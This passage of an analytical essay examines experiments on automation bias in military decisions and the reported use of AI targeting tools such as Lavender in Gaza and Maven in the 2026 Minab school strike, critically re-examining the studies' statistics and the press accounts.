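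The robot's physical presence made no difference, and human-like conversation made little difference. Online participants reversed their identifications in 65.1% of cases when the text-box machine disagreed and in 68% to 69% of cases when either talking robot did. Participants' confidence in their first answer mattered more. Students who kept that answer had been 66% confident in it on average, while those who changed it had been 49% confident. When the AI agreed with participants, their confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement carried no information.

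It is less clear whether people could tell good advice from bad. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants in both experiments were more likely to drop a wrong first answer than a right one. The students' results fit this, implying that they dropped about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones when contradicted. But the same calculation for the online adults gives 62% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones, the opposite pattern, which does not fit the paper's statistical model.

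Holbrook and colleagues call the behaviour overtrust. A sceptic could reply that people who are unsure do well to defer to a machine built for the task, and the online adults did rate the robot as more capable than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 out of 5). The researchers suggest that participants might have noticed that something was wrong with an adviser that disagreed half the time. But the disagreement alone could not show them where the fault lay. If a participant is right with probability *p* and the robot with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they disagree with probability

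*p*(1−*q*) + *q*(1−*p*)

This equals one half only if *p* or *q* is one half, so constant disagreement suggests that one of the two is guessing but not which one. A participant who was about 55% confident, the average in both experiments, could easily have concluded that she was the one guessing. Her deference was consistent with her opinion of the robot, but she had almost no basis for that opinion because she had seen no evidence of the robot's accuracy. Reasoned skepticism would have meant not relying on the robot until she had seen some.

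Participants were also less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Bad advice to hold fire may therefore be more persuasive than bad advice to kill, at least in a simulation. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real targeting procedures and recommend repeating the work with military and medical staff. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so the results do not show that people defer more to a machine than to a colleague.

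### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

Kahn and colleagues included a human adviser and used a task in which people could check the advice. Participants compared an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had five practice rounds without a time limit and learned after each whether they had been right. Then they identified ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. They could see enough to be certain of the answer in the five easier rounds, but at least one feature was completely hidden in the five harder ones.

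After answering, participants received the opinion of an AI or a human analyst and could then revise their answer, except in about one round in nine, when they received no advice and could not revise. The researchers randomly varied who gave the opinion, whether it was right, and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn first ran this experiment in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries and published the results in 2024. They found that over-reliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI, and compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. For the new comparison, Kahn and colleagues reused the data from the 702 people in that sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university, and ran the experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy,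 in May 2025.

The analysis covered the easier rounds in which the adviser was an AI. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). According to the paper, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. The authors conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but no less prone to algorithm aversion.

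### What the percentages count

The paper's regression gives higher rates of automation bias, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. It compares the groups while adjusting for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI, and an index of knowledge of and experience with AI. Its rates are higher mainly because it leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. These should be about half of the 516 and 1,592 rounds, because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right. Dividing the same errors by half as many rounds roughly doubles the rate, so the public's 143 errors are 9% of 1,592 rounds but 18% of 796.

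Even the higher figures understate how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, because the denominator includes rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong and the advice only repeated it. If first answers were as accurate as those in the practice rounds, 52% for the public and 77% for cadets, wrong AI advice overturned about 35% of the public's right answers and 11% of the cadets'. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they suggest that the gap between the groups was wider than the headline figures show.

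The 45% figure for rejected advice has a more serious problem. If half of the public's 1,592 rounds came with right advice, Kahn and colleagues count that advice as rejected in 718 of about 796 rounds, or 90%. They count people as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it, so the 718 almost certainly include everyone who had already given the right answer and kept it. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but it almost certainly also counts agreement as rejection. Their figures therefore do not give a false override rate for either group or show that cadets and the public are equally averse to algorithms.

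### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues infer that military education and exposure to AI probably made the cadets more discriminating about advice, although they say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences. The cadets seemed to respond to evidence about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public's rates were almost identical at 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's summary table gives overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups, so the comparison is more reliable than the rates themselves. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

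The cadets' attitudes were consistent with this. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 6.9 points, while more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points. Yet cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting and to think that it has many good uses.

The gap has several other possible explanations. One is that the cadets were much better at the task before they received any advice. The public scored 52% in practice, barely above chance on a question with two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The difference between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores. But those scores come from only five rounds and are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the cadets' advantage.

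Three years also separated the surveys. Kahn and colleagues give three reasons why this should not matter. They argue that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, that the average person's understanding of AI may have changed little, especially outside the United States, and that the most important difference between the groups is the cadets' training. The first reason holds for the identification itself, but the experiment measured how people respond to advice labelled as coming from an AI, and experience with chatbots could have changed that. Kahn and colleagues accept that cadets' greater exposure to AI tools since 2022 accounts for some of their higher scores on AI knowledge and experience. The third reason assumes what the comparison is supposed to establish.

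The cadets were also volunteers. The course director invited 529, and 45% completed the survey for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total. Those who took part may have been more conscientious or more interested in the subject than those who did not. Cadets may also have been more careful than other students before they arrived at West Point, because it selects its applicants and cadets expect to use such systems in combat.

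The regression casts doubt on the proposed explanation that learning about AI protected people from automation bias. If it had, those with more knowledge and experience of AI should have made fewer errors, but the index of AI background did not predict errors. Selection, motivation or other parts of military training may be the cause instead. Comparing new cadets with final-year cadets would help to separate these possibilities, and randomly assigning cadets to a training course would do so better.

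The experiment also did not test for errors of omission. Participants could not revise their answers when they received no advice, so the results could not show whether people become less watchful when an AI is silent. Cadets who are good at rejecting a wrong identification might still miss an aircraft that the system never flagged.

### A robot's advice on whose lives to risk

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) tested advice on a question of values. For three months, 62 US military cadets took part in command-and-control simulations with an assistant that gathered intelligence and helped validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians and no soldiers to saving all the soldiers and no civilians. After they chose, their assistant recommended in writing that they minimise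 total deaths, which here meant that more civilians would die, and they chose again. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

The first recommendation changed the choices of 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot (49%) and 10 of the 21 advised by a human (48%). Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite recommendation, and about half of the 30 ended with their original choice. Every change in the last round was towards sparing civilians. The researchers call this a moral rebound, in which people reassert their own values once they are offered a reason to.

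Another interpretation is that the cadets were easily swayed in both directions. The study cannot show which interpretation is right, because no group answered the question three times without advice. Some cadets might have changed their minds merely because they were asked again, or because they took the repeated question to mean that their first answer was unsatisfactory. The nearly equal rates also do not prove that a robot is as persuasive as a person. The groups were so small that the data are compatible with a true difference of 25 percentage points in either direction.

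The cadets' explanations are similar to earlier findings that people can distrust artificial moral advisers and still follow them. Some cadets advised by a robot wrote that a computer program does not know what is morally right, yet the robot group changed their choices as often as the human group. In fewer than 8% of explanations, cadets said they were simply following the assistant. Most gave moral reasons, such as the number of lives saved or the duty of soldiers to bear the risks of war. A commander who read only these explanations would not learn how much the advice had contributed to the decision. The order of the advice may also matter, since the same assistant changed many cadets' choices in one direction and then the other.

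### Labels on a gunner's screen

In experiments funded by the Australian Army, cadets appeared to ignore the AI. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes two rounds of tests at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each cadet played a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In every clip, a stranger appeared near the colleagues and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The object was a rifle or a camera in one series, and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadets had orders to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

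Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones, and the rest had none. The labels looked like those from vision AI, software that draws a box around an object on a screen and names it. The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels had no effect on them. The researchers thought the clips might have been too easy, so they darkened and blurred the footage for another 27 cadets.

The labels still had no statistically significant effect. In the blurred footage, cadets decided correctly in 72.2% of clips with wrong labels, 69.4% with right labels and 66.7% with none. Each percentage is based on only about 108 decisions, so an effect of ten points in either direction could easily have gone undetected. The researchers' earlier pilot study had suggested that labels had some influence.

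In the clips with a camera, cadets often shot the person holding it, which the researchers attribute to the camera's unusual shape. Using a model, the researchers estimate that when the figure wore military clothing and the label was wrong, cadets correctly held fire 32% of the time in clear footage and 20% in blurred footage. Correct labels did not significantly improve the decisions, although such software is meant to identify unfamiliar objects.

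The cadets may have been too quick to shoot, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that they were hesitant. For the clear footage, the researchers read 96.1% as accuracy in clips where the right decision was to hold fire, and 68.9% as accuracy in clips where it was to shoot. The clips were divided about equally between the two, so overall accuracy would then have been about 82.5%, but the paper gives 77.6%. The figures are consistent if 96.1% of the decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of the decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, nearly a third of the shots were at someone holding a camera or a phone.

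Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggest reasons for the lack of effect in the same experiments. They had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them entirely. People may also prefer what they can see for themselves. Many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake. This resembles the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst described, but it was reasonable here. The labels were wrong as often as they were right, so cadets lost little by ignoring them when judging whether an object was a weapon. The same reaction to a system that was right 95% of the time would be a serious mistake.

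### What could reconcile the results

The experiments differed in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Experiment | What participants could check | Time allowed | What they knew about the adviser | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Only their memory | Images flashed for 650 milliseconds; no limit on the answer | It could make mistakes; they never saw the results | Most gave way when it disagreed |
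| Kahn and colleagues, easier rounds | Aircraft features against a guide | 10 or 7 seconds | It was well tested or still in testing | Wrong AI advice misled the public in about 18% of cases and cadets in about 8% |
| *Robots in the moral loop* | Casualty figures, but there was no right answer | No stated limit | They had worked with it for three months | About half changed their choice |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | The video itself | About 20 seconds | It could be wrong; they could spot mistakes | No significant effect |

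The results best fit the explanation that people defer less when they can check the advice. They deferred most when the evidence had disappeared before the robot gave its opinion, and least when it stayed on the screen beside the label. Checking also lets people discover that an adviser is unreliable. Holbrook's participants and the Australian cadets were both warned about mistakes, but only the cadets could catch the system making one. A warning alone therefore does not seem enough to make people sceptical.

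Task difficulty probably affects reliance on AI advice by making people doubt their own judgment. In the drone simulation, people deferred to the AI when they felt unsure and kept their own answers when they felt sure. In the Australian study, blurring the footage lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 69.4%, but cadets were even more confident that they had decided correctly. That may be why they still made no measurable use of the labels. If people consult an AI only when they feel unsure, its advice can lead them to abandon correct answers they doubt, but it cannot correct mistakes they are sure about, such as taking a camera for a weapon.

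The evidence on time pressure is weaker. Some Australian cadets found the clips too slow, and the researchers suspect the cadets would have relied more on the labels if they had had less time. This is plausible, but Holbrook's participants had little time to look and as long as they liked to think before answering, and they still deferred. Kahn and colleagues did vary the time limit, but they also varied how much of the aircraft was hidden, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of time.

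Making the adviser a robot in the room, or a person instead of a machine, had little effect in the experiments that tried it. Describing it as well tested nearly doubled how often cadets at West Point changed their answers, even though it was no more accurate than the adviser it was compared with. Their response was sensible if the description was true, but a false description would mislead them. If an army tells its officers that a system has passed extensive tests, it can expect more of them to follow the system's advice, so the tests need to cover the conditions in which they will use it.

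The timing of the advice may matter as well. Participants in the drone, aircraft and robot-adviser experiments committed to an answer before receiving advice, so disagreement directly challenged their answer. Holbrook's talking robots objected again before the decision to fire, saying, for example, "I still think these are allies". The Australian labels were on the screen from the start and were easy to overlook.

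All three experiments with targets also used advice that was right only about half the time, which is no better than chance on a question with two answers. They show how readily people accept worthless advice, but not how often they would reject good advice from an accurate system. That matters for a reviewer of a real target list, who might see dozens of correct recommendations before a wrong one. Having agreed with the system so often, she would have better reason to trust it than Holbrook's participants had, but would also find the wrong recommendation harder to catch.

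## Lavender: target lists in Gaza

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, draws on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who worked with a target list during the war in Gaza. They described a system called Lavender that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Four said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them as junior militants. About two weeks into the war, the army checked a random sample of several hundred and found that Lavender had identified 90% correctly. After that, the officers said, the army told them in effect to treat a mark as an order. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, to confirm that it was a man.

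The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify every target independently. Its claim that it did not use AI to predict who was a terrorist is hard to reconcile with footage of a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained. In the lecture, an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants.

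Two American newspapers later found that the checking of Lavender's recommendations varied. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, reported that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. Before the war, the rules required two pieces of human intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, and the army cut this to one when the war began. But one soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked without any corroboration, and another person said that at times the only check was that the target was male.

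*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, found similar variation. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas. Three officers said a listing in Lavender was enough in other units. The military denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. The soldiers and officials who spoke to the Times also described Lavender as one of several databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is closer to the IDF's description.

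The reports therefore support the claim that some officers accepted Lavender's marks with almost no checking, but not that the whole army did so throughout the war. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) suggests that the IDF was describing how it designed the tools and procedures, while the officers were describing how people used them in the first weeks.

### From data to strike

One officer told +972 Magazine that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because Hamas fighters had passed their phones on to someone else, such as a brother.

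The process that could make this man a target began with the training data. The computer scientist Rainer Rehak said in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, a September 2026 interview, that Lavender used positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers give the software confirmed examples of one group, here militants, and treat everyone else as unknown. Someone therefore had to decide who counted as a militant, which was the first moral choice. A source who had worked with the training team told +972 Magazine that the examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Including them would have raised the scores of other civilians with similar communication patterns.

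The software then scored the man by comparing his data with those examples. According to Dwoskin, a person's score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed his address or phone number. Displaced people often change both in any war. Suppose this man scores 85 because his phone has his brother's history.

Officers chose the score above which someone became a potential target, and with it the rate of error they would tolerate. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days when they ran out of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. He also said that 37,000 potential targets was a peak, because the number depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. For example, if officers lowered the threshold from 90 to 80 because they needed more targets, a man who scored 85 would become one, although nothing about him had changed.

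An officer might then check him for 20 seconds and confirm that he is male. This check cannot catch the mistake, nor can it catch any other man whom Lavender has wrongly marked. An analyst who spent half an hour listening to his calls might notice that the phone had a new owner. Deciding how much to check before putting a man's life at risk was another moral choice.

Finally, officers had to find the marked person and decide whether to strike. Software called Where's Daddy? alerted them when he entered his family home. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings that militants supposedly used. Kingsley reported that on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack that began the war, the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. +972 Magazine's sources put the limit at 15 or 20 civilians for a strike on a junior militant.

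Officers often estimated the number of bystanders by assuming that a building's residents had fled at the same rate as the rest of the neighbourhood, which they judged from phone signals. If 40 people had lived in the target's building and phone use suggested that a quarter of the neighbourhood remained, the estimate would be 10. If 30 people were actually sheltering there, the strike would wrongly pass a limit of 20 bystanders.

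### How many mistakes, and how long to look for them

At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 people contains 3,700 who should not be on it. This is not an estimate of deaths, since nobody has published how many people on the list the IDF attacked. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two. Others said the army approved Lavender's sweeping use around then.

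The 10% error rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could plausibly have been from about 7% to 13%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The checkers also judged affiliation with Hamas by the army's definition. If that definition was as loose as the one the training team used, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result.

A bigger problem is that the error rate depends on the threshold. Suppose 20,000 people pass a strict threshold and 10% of them are mistakes. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 people, 30% of whom are mistakes. The list now has 7,100 mistakes, or 19%. These numbers are invented, but lowering the threshold generally raises the error rate, because people with lower scores should be less likely to be militants if the scores are at all informative. A sample drawn at the strict threshold would not reveal the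 higher error rate among the people added later.

The time needed to check the list depends on how long a reviewer spends on each person. Dwoskin reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli target centre around the clock. If they worked in three equal shifts, about 100 would be on duty at any time.

| Time per person | Reviewer hours for 37,000 people | Duration with 100 reviewers always on duty |
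|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 | 19 hours |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 8 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 | 11 weeks |

Checking each person for 30 minutes instead of 20 seconds would have taken about 18,300 more hours. That is five hours of work for each of the 3,700 people wrongly marked, or ten hours for each mistake caught if the longer check found only half of them. The centre could not have assigned all its staff to this, because they also vetted the Gospel's recommendations. Still, the army could have checked the whole list much more carefully in weeks at most if it had been willing to strike more slowly.

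A longer check also adds errors when reviewers reject correct identifications. At 90% accuracy, reviewers who caught half of the mistakes would add more errors than they removed if they wrongly rejected more than 5.6% of the militants. A higher rejection rate could be acceptable if killing the wrong man is worse than missing a militant.

Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* ("Who chooses the targets in Gaza?") summarises an opinion article by Amy Neustein, who argues that the hostages in Gaza and foreign pressure for a shorter war left Israel too little time to rely on human checks alone. She suggests that without automation the army might have used less accurate methods. This is a reason to use Lavender to find suspects, but it does not show that officers had no time to examine the evidence before bombing a junior militant's home.

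Elliott made a similar calculation about legal review. The Israeli Air Force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guessed that about ten military lawyers were on duty, which would have allowed about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target. He doubted that they could review targets diligently at that pace. A former military lawyer replied that not every target file needs a lawyer, and that well-trained commanders can make many such decisions themselves. Elliott accepted that the army had probably validated some targets before the war.

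### Deference or an accepted error rate

Commentators often treat Lavender as a case of automation bias. For example, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) discusses it alongside the American Maven system as a possible case of over-reliance on AI. Kahn and colleagues disagree, writing that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted.

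Their first claim goes too far. Dwoskin, whom they cite, reports that checks took from three minutes to five hours, which does suggest that very short checks were not universal. But she also reports that officers sometimes checked only the target's sex or nothing at all.

The second claim has better support, much of it from +972 Magazine's sources. The army measured an error rate, judged it acceptable and told officers that they did not need to examine the underlying intelligence. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one source said. Another defended the policy by saying that junior militants were not worth an analyst's time. Officers who follow such an instruction may not particularly trust the software, and training them to resist automation bias would change little. The reported policy fits Parasuraman and Riley's category of automation abuse better than it fits automation bias.

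But commanders can also trust a system too much. If the reports are right, commanders approved Lavender on the basis of one sample and then let officers lower the threshold, so the accuracy figure they relied on may no longer have applied. Dwoskin also reported that intelligence reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. Commanders who could not tell the difference had no way to adjust their trust to the source.

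B. said he trusted the software because he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, since grief and anger can distort judgement. But testing his view would require comparing Lavender's error rate with that of analysts working under the same pressure without it, and no such comparison is public.

### Why a reliable score is not enough

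Even if Lavender's scores had been statistically calibrated and every officer had trusted them exactly as much as their accuracy warranted, an officer looking at a man with a 90% chance of being a militant would still have had to decide whether that was high enough to justify killing him.

The answer depends on *w*, which here is how many times worse it is to kill the wrong man than to leave a militant alive. Let *p* be the probability that the man is a militant. Ignoring bystanders, striking has an expected cost of (1−*p*)*w* and holding back has an expected cost of *p*. Striking is the better choice only if

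*w* < *p*/(1−*p*)

An officer who strikes when the probability that the target is a militant is 90% is treating a wrongful killing as less than nine times as bad as a missed militant. At 70%, the ratio must be below 2.3. Someone who thinks a wrongful killing is 20 times as bad would need a probability above 95%. Better data could improve the estimate of the probability, *p*, but would not settle how much worse a wrongful killing is, *w*. Some people would reject the calculation altogether because they think a man is entitled to have someone examine the evidence against him before he is killed, however accurate the list is on average. The IDF's stated rule that analysts must examine each target independently is closer to this view.

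The limit on bystander deaths matters more than the error rate. If officers make ten strikes that each kill the maximum of 20 bystanders, and one of the ten targets is a mistake, 201 civilians die. Perfect identification would save the 21 killed in the mistaken strike, but the other 180 would still die in strikes on men whom Lavender had identified correctly.

Commanders also changed this limit without any reported change in Lavender's accuracy. B. said it fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. Kingsley reported that for many strikes in earlier wars, officers had to conclude that no civilian would be hurt, and that from November 2023 the army halved the limit for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

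### The missing audit

Later reports confirm that the IDF widely used Lavender, Where's Daddy? and the Gospel, including one by Sophia Goodfriend in the London Review of Books that drew on her own sources. These reports have not settled how often Lavender was wrong. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that the 10% figure came from sources' accounts of an internal assessment and was not independently audited.

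An audit would need to establish who died in each strike and whether the target was a militant. According to Kingsley, 11 officers said that the military rarely tried to count civilian deaths even when it reviewed a strike. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, a Turkish state broadcaster's report that is openly hostile to Israel, summarises a more recent +972 investigation. According to the report, the army recorded people as terrorists if it killed them after an algorithm had marked them as such, and it had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026. If that is accurate, the man with his brother's phone would appear in the records as a dead militant, and his death would count as evidence that Lavender worked.

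## The Iran war: the Minab school strike and the false report on a Chinese ship

In the Iran war of 2026, the US military reportedly bombed a primary school because a target record was years out of date, and later nearly boarded a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. People made the final decision both times. They called off the boarding after examining the intelligence more closely, but no reviewer stopped the strike on the school. As of late October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the strike, so most of the evidence comes from unnamed officials.

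### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that satellite images from 2013 showed a single compound, while images from 2016 showed the school fenced off from the base, with its own entrance. The New Indian Express, summarising a September 2026 Bloomberg report on the unpublished inquiry, says that a playground and sports markings were also visible from above.

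American records still listed the site as an IRGC facility. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Citing the Los Angeles Times, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that people reviewed the building several times without updating the database. The database is centred on MIDB, a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry and whose automated replacement is years behind schedule. The correct information was also public. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) mentions that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

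Albergotti also describes how planners usually prepare a strike on a fixed site. They choose the site in advance and add it to a list that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has built over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list. In the last 24 to 48 hours, reviewers look at each target again, and if something seems wrong they can ask for software that compares satellite images and marks changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab, or whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

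According to Bloomberg's sources, diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. A single team working around the clock for three days would have had about four minutes for each of 1,000 targets, and ten teams would have had about 43 minutes. The number of teams is not public.

Three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Such alerts are easy to dismiss when they appear on every old record. Suppose 600 of 1,000 targets have old records and five of those records are wrong. Staff who follow up every alert will find nothing wrong 595 times. But if each check takes an hour, 50 analysts can finish all 600 in one 12-hour shift. These numbers are invented, but bypassing the real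 alerts may likewise have saved the planners very little time compared with what was at stake.

### The deaths and the unpublished inquiry

American officials suspected early on that their own forces were responsible. Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, another summary of Bloomberg's report. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) stated that by 11 March a preliminary military finding had attributed the strike to the United States. The Public's Radio reported that a formal investigation would include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike. More than 120 days after the strike, Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had neither accepted blame directly nor released the findings. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab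 Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections.

The published death tolls differ, and some count only children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. Iranian state media later gave 168 as the number of children killed.

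| Origin of the figure | Reported by | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission | EconoTimes | 157, including 123 children |
| News report on the opening of the US investigation | The Public's Radio | At least 165 |
| UN communication of July 2026 | EconoTimes | At least 168, not a final count |
| News report on the preliminary US finding | The Intercept | At least 175, most of them children |
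| Iranian state media | The New Arab | 168 children and 14 teachers |

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but its finding is not binding. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued on narrower grounds that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require of an attacker.

The delay also affects how much anyone should have trusted the remaining records. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days that old information had caused the mistake at Minab. If so, they had reason to doubt other old records while thousands of strikes were still to come. No public account says whether anyone rechecked those records.

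### What Maven did

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme to detect people and vehicles in drone footage. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests about its involvement, and the software company Palantir took over much of the work. The name now covers both image-recognition software and the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that brings satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data together on one screen.

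Planners can use Maven to build a strike plan in minutes instead of hours. It suggests targets, helps rank them and helps staff choose munitions. It also summarises documents using language models, including Claude, whose developer Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Five people told the Washington Post that American and Israeli forces were both using Maven in the Iran campaign. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Maven, with Claude embedded, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign.

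That number is close to the number of targets American forces struck, but nobody has published the two lists, so it is impossible to say how far they overlapped. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Central Command, said on 11 March that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. In the same statement, which Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* quotes, he said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days.

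Livingstone gives Maven an accuracy of roughly 60%. Press accounts of earlier army tests reported a similar rate for how often its image-recognition software correctly identified objects such as tanks. That figure does little to explain the Minab strike, because nobody has reported that the software mistook a playground for a barracks, and a program that recognised every tank could still have passed on a database entry that listed the school as an IRGC facility.

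### Two accounts of the cause

Albergotti reported in Semafor on 18 March that his sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who compile target lists. They said these people had overlooked changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or never entered it in the database. They also said that the military used AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets, so it would have mattered less for a fixed site that had been on a list for years. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer comparison of images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

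In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the inquiry who also described an old classification and dated imagery, but who listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended attacking the school site on the first day. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

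The two accounts largely fit together. Semafor's headline treats human error and AI error as alternatives, but relying too much on software is a human error. People had let the record go out of date, and others apparently assumed that Maven would detect the problem. If Palantir has described its product correctly, they relied on Maven for a check it was not performing. Taking the lack of a warning as reassurance would be an error of omission. Albergotti may well be right that software could have found the school, but nobody is known to have run such a search.

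CNN's report of ignored alerts complicates this. If staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence while the target-development platform was already displaying warnings about it, they relied on the absence of warnings from Maven and ignored the platform's. The staff who relied on Maven may not have been the ones who ignored the alerts. The alerts may also have marked records only as old, whereas staff expected Maven to identify which old records were wrong. The published accounts don't establish whether either was the case.

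The evidence that Maven was at fault is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the database was. Several news organisations, drawing on different sources, agree that the database record was wrong, that the military was using Maven in the campaign and that people approved the target. Only Bloomberg's sources have said that Maven recommended the site and that staff trusted it too much. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he offered no new evidence.

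It is also unclear whether the school would have been spared without Maven. The site had been on file as a military target for more than a decade, and earlier human reviews had not corrected the error, so a slower process using the same database might also have led to the strike. But without such software, staff might not have been able to prepare more than 1,000 targets in a few days. With fewer targets, they might have postponed this one or had time to look at a recent photograph. AI could therefore have contributed by making the pace of the attack possible, even if it gave no bad advice.

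### Why several reviewers missed the same error

According to Bloomberg's sources, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders all handled the target, and confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. Even this many reviewers can catch an error only if they see evidence of it.

Let *s* be the share of wrong targets that a careful reviewer could recognise from the evidence she sees, and let *c* be the chance that she does recognise such a target. If *n* reviewers see the same evidence and judge it separately, the share of wrong targets that they all miss is

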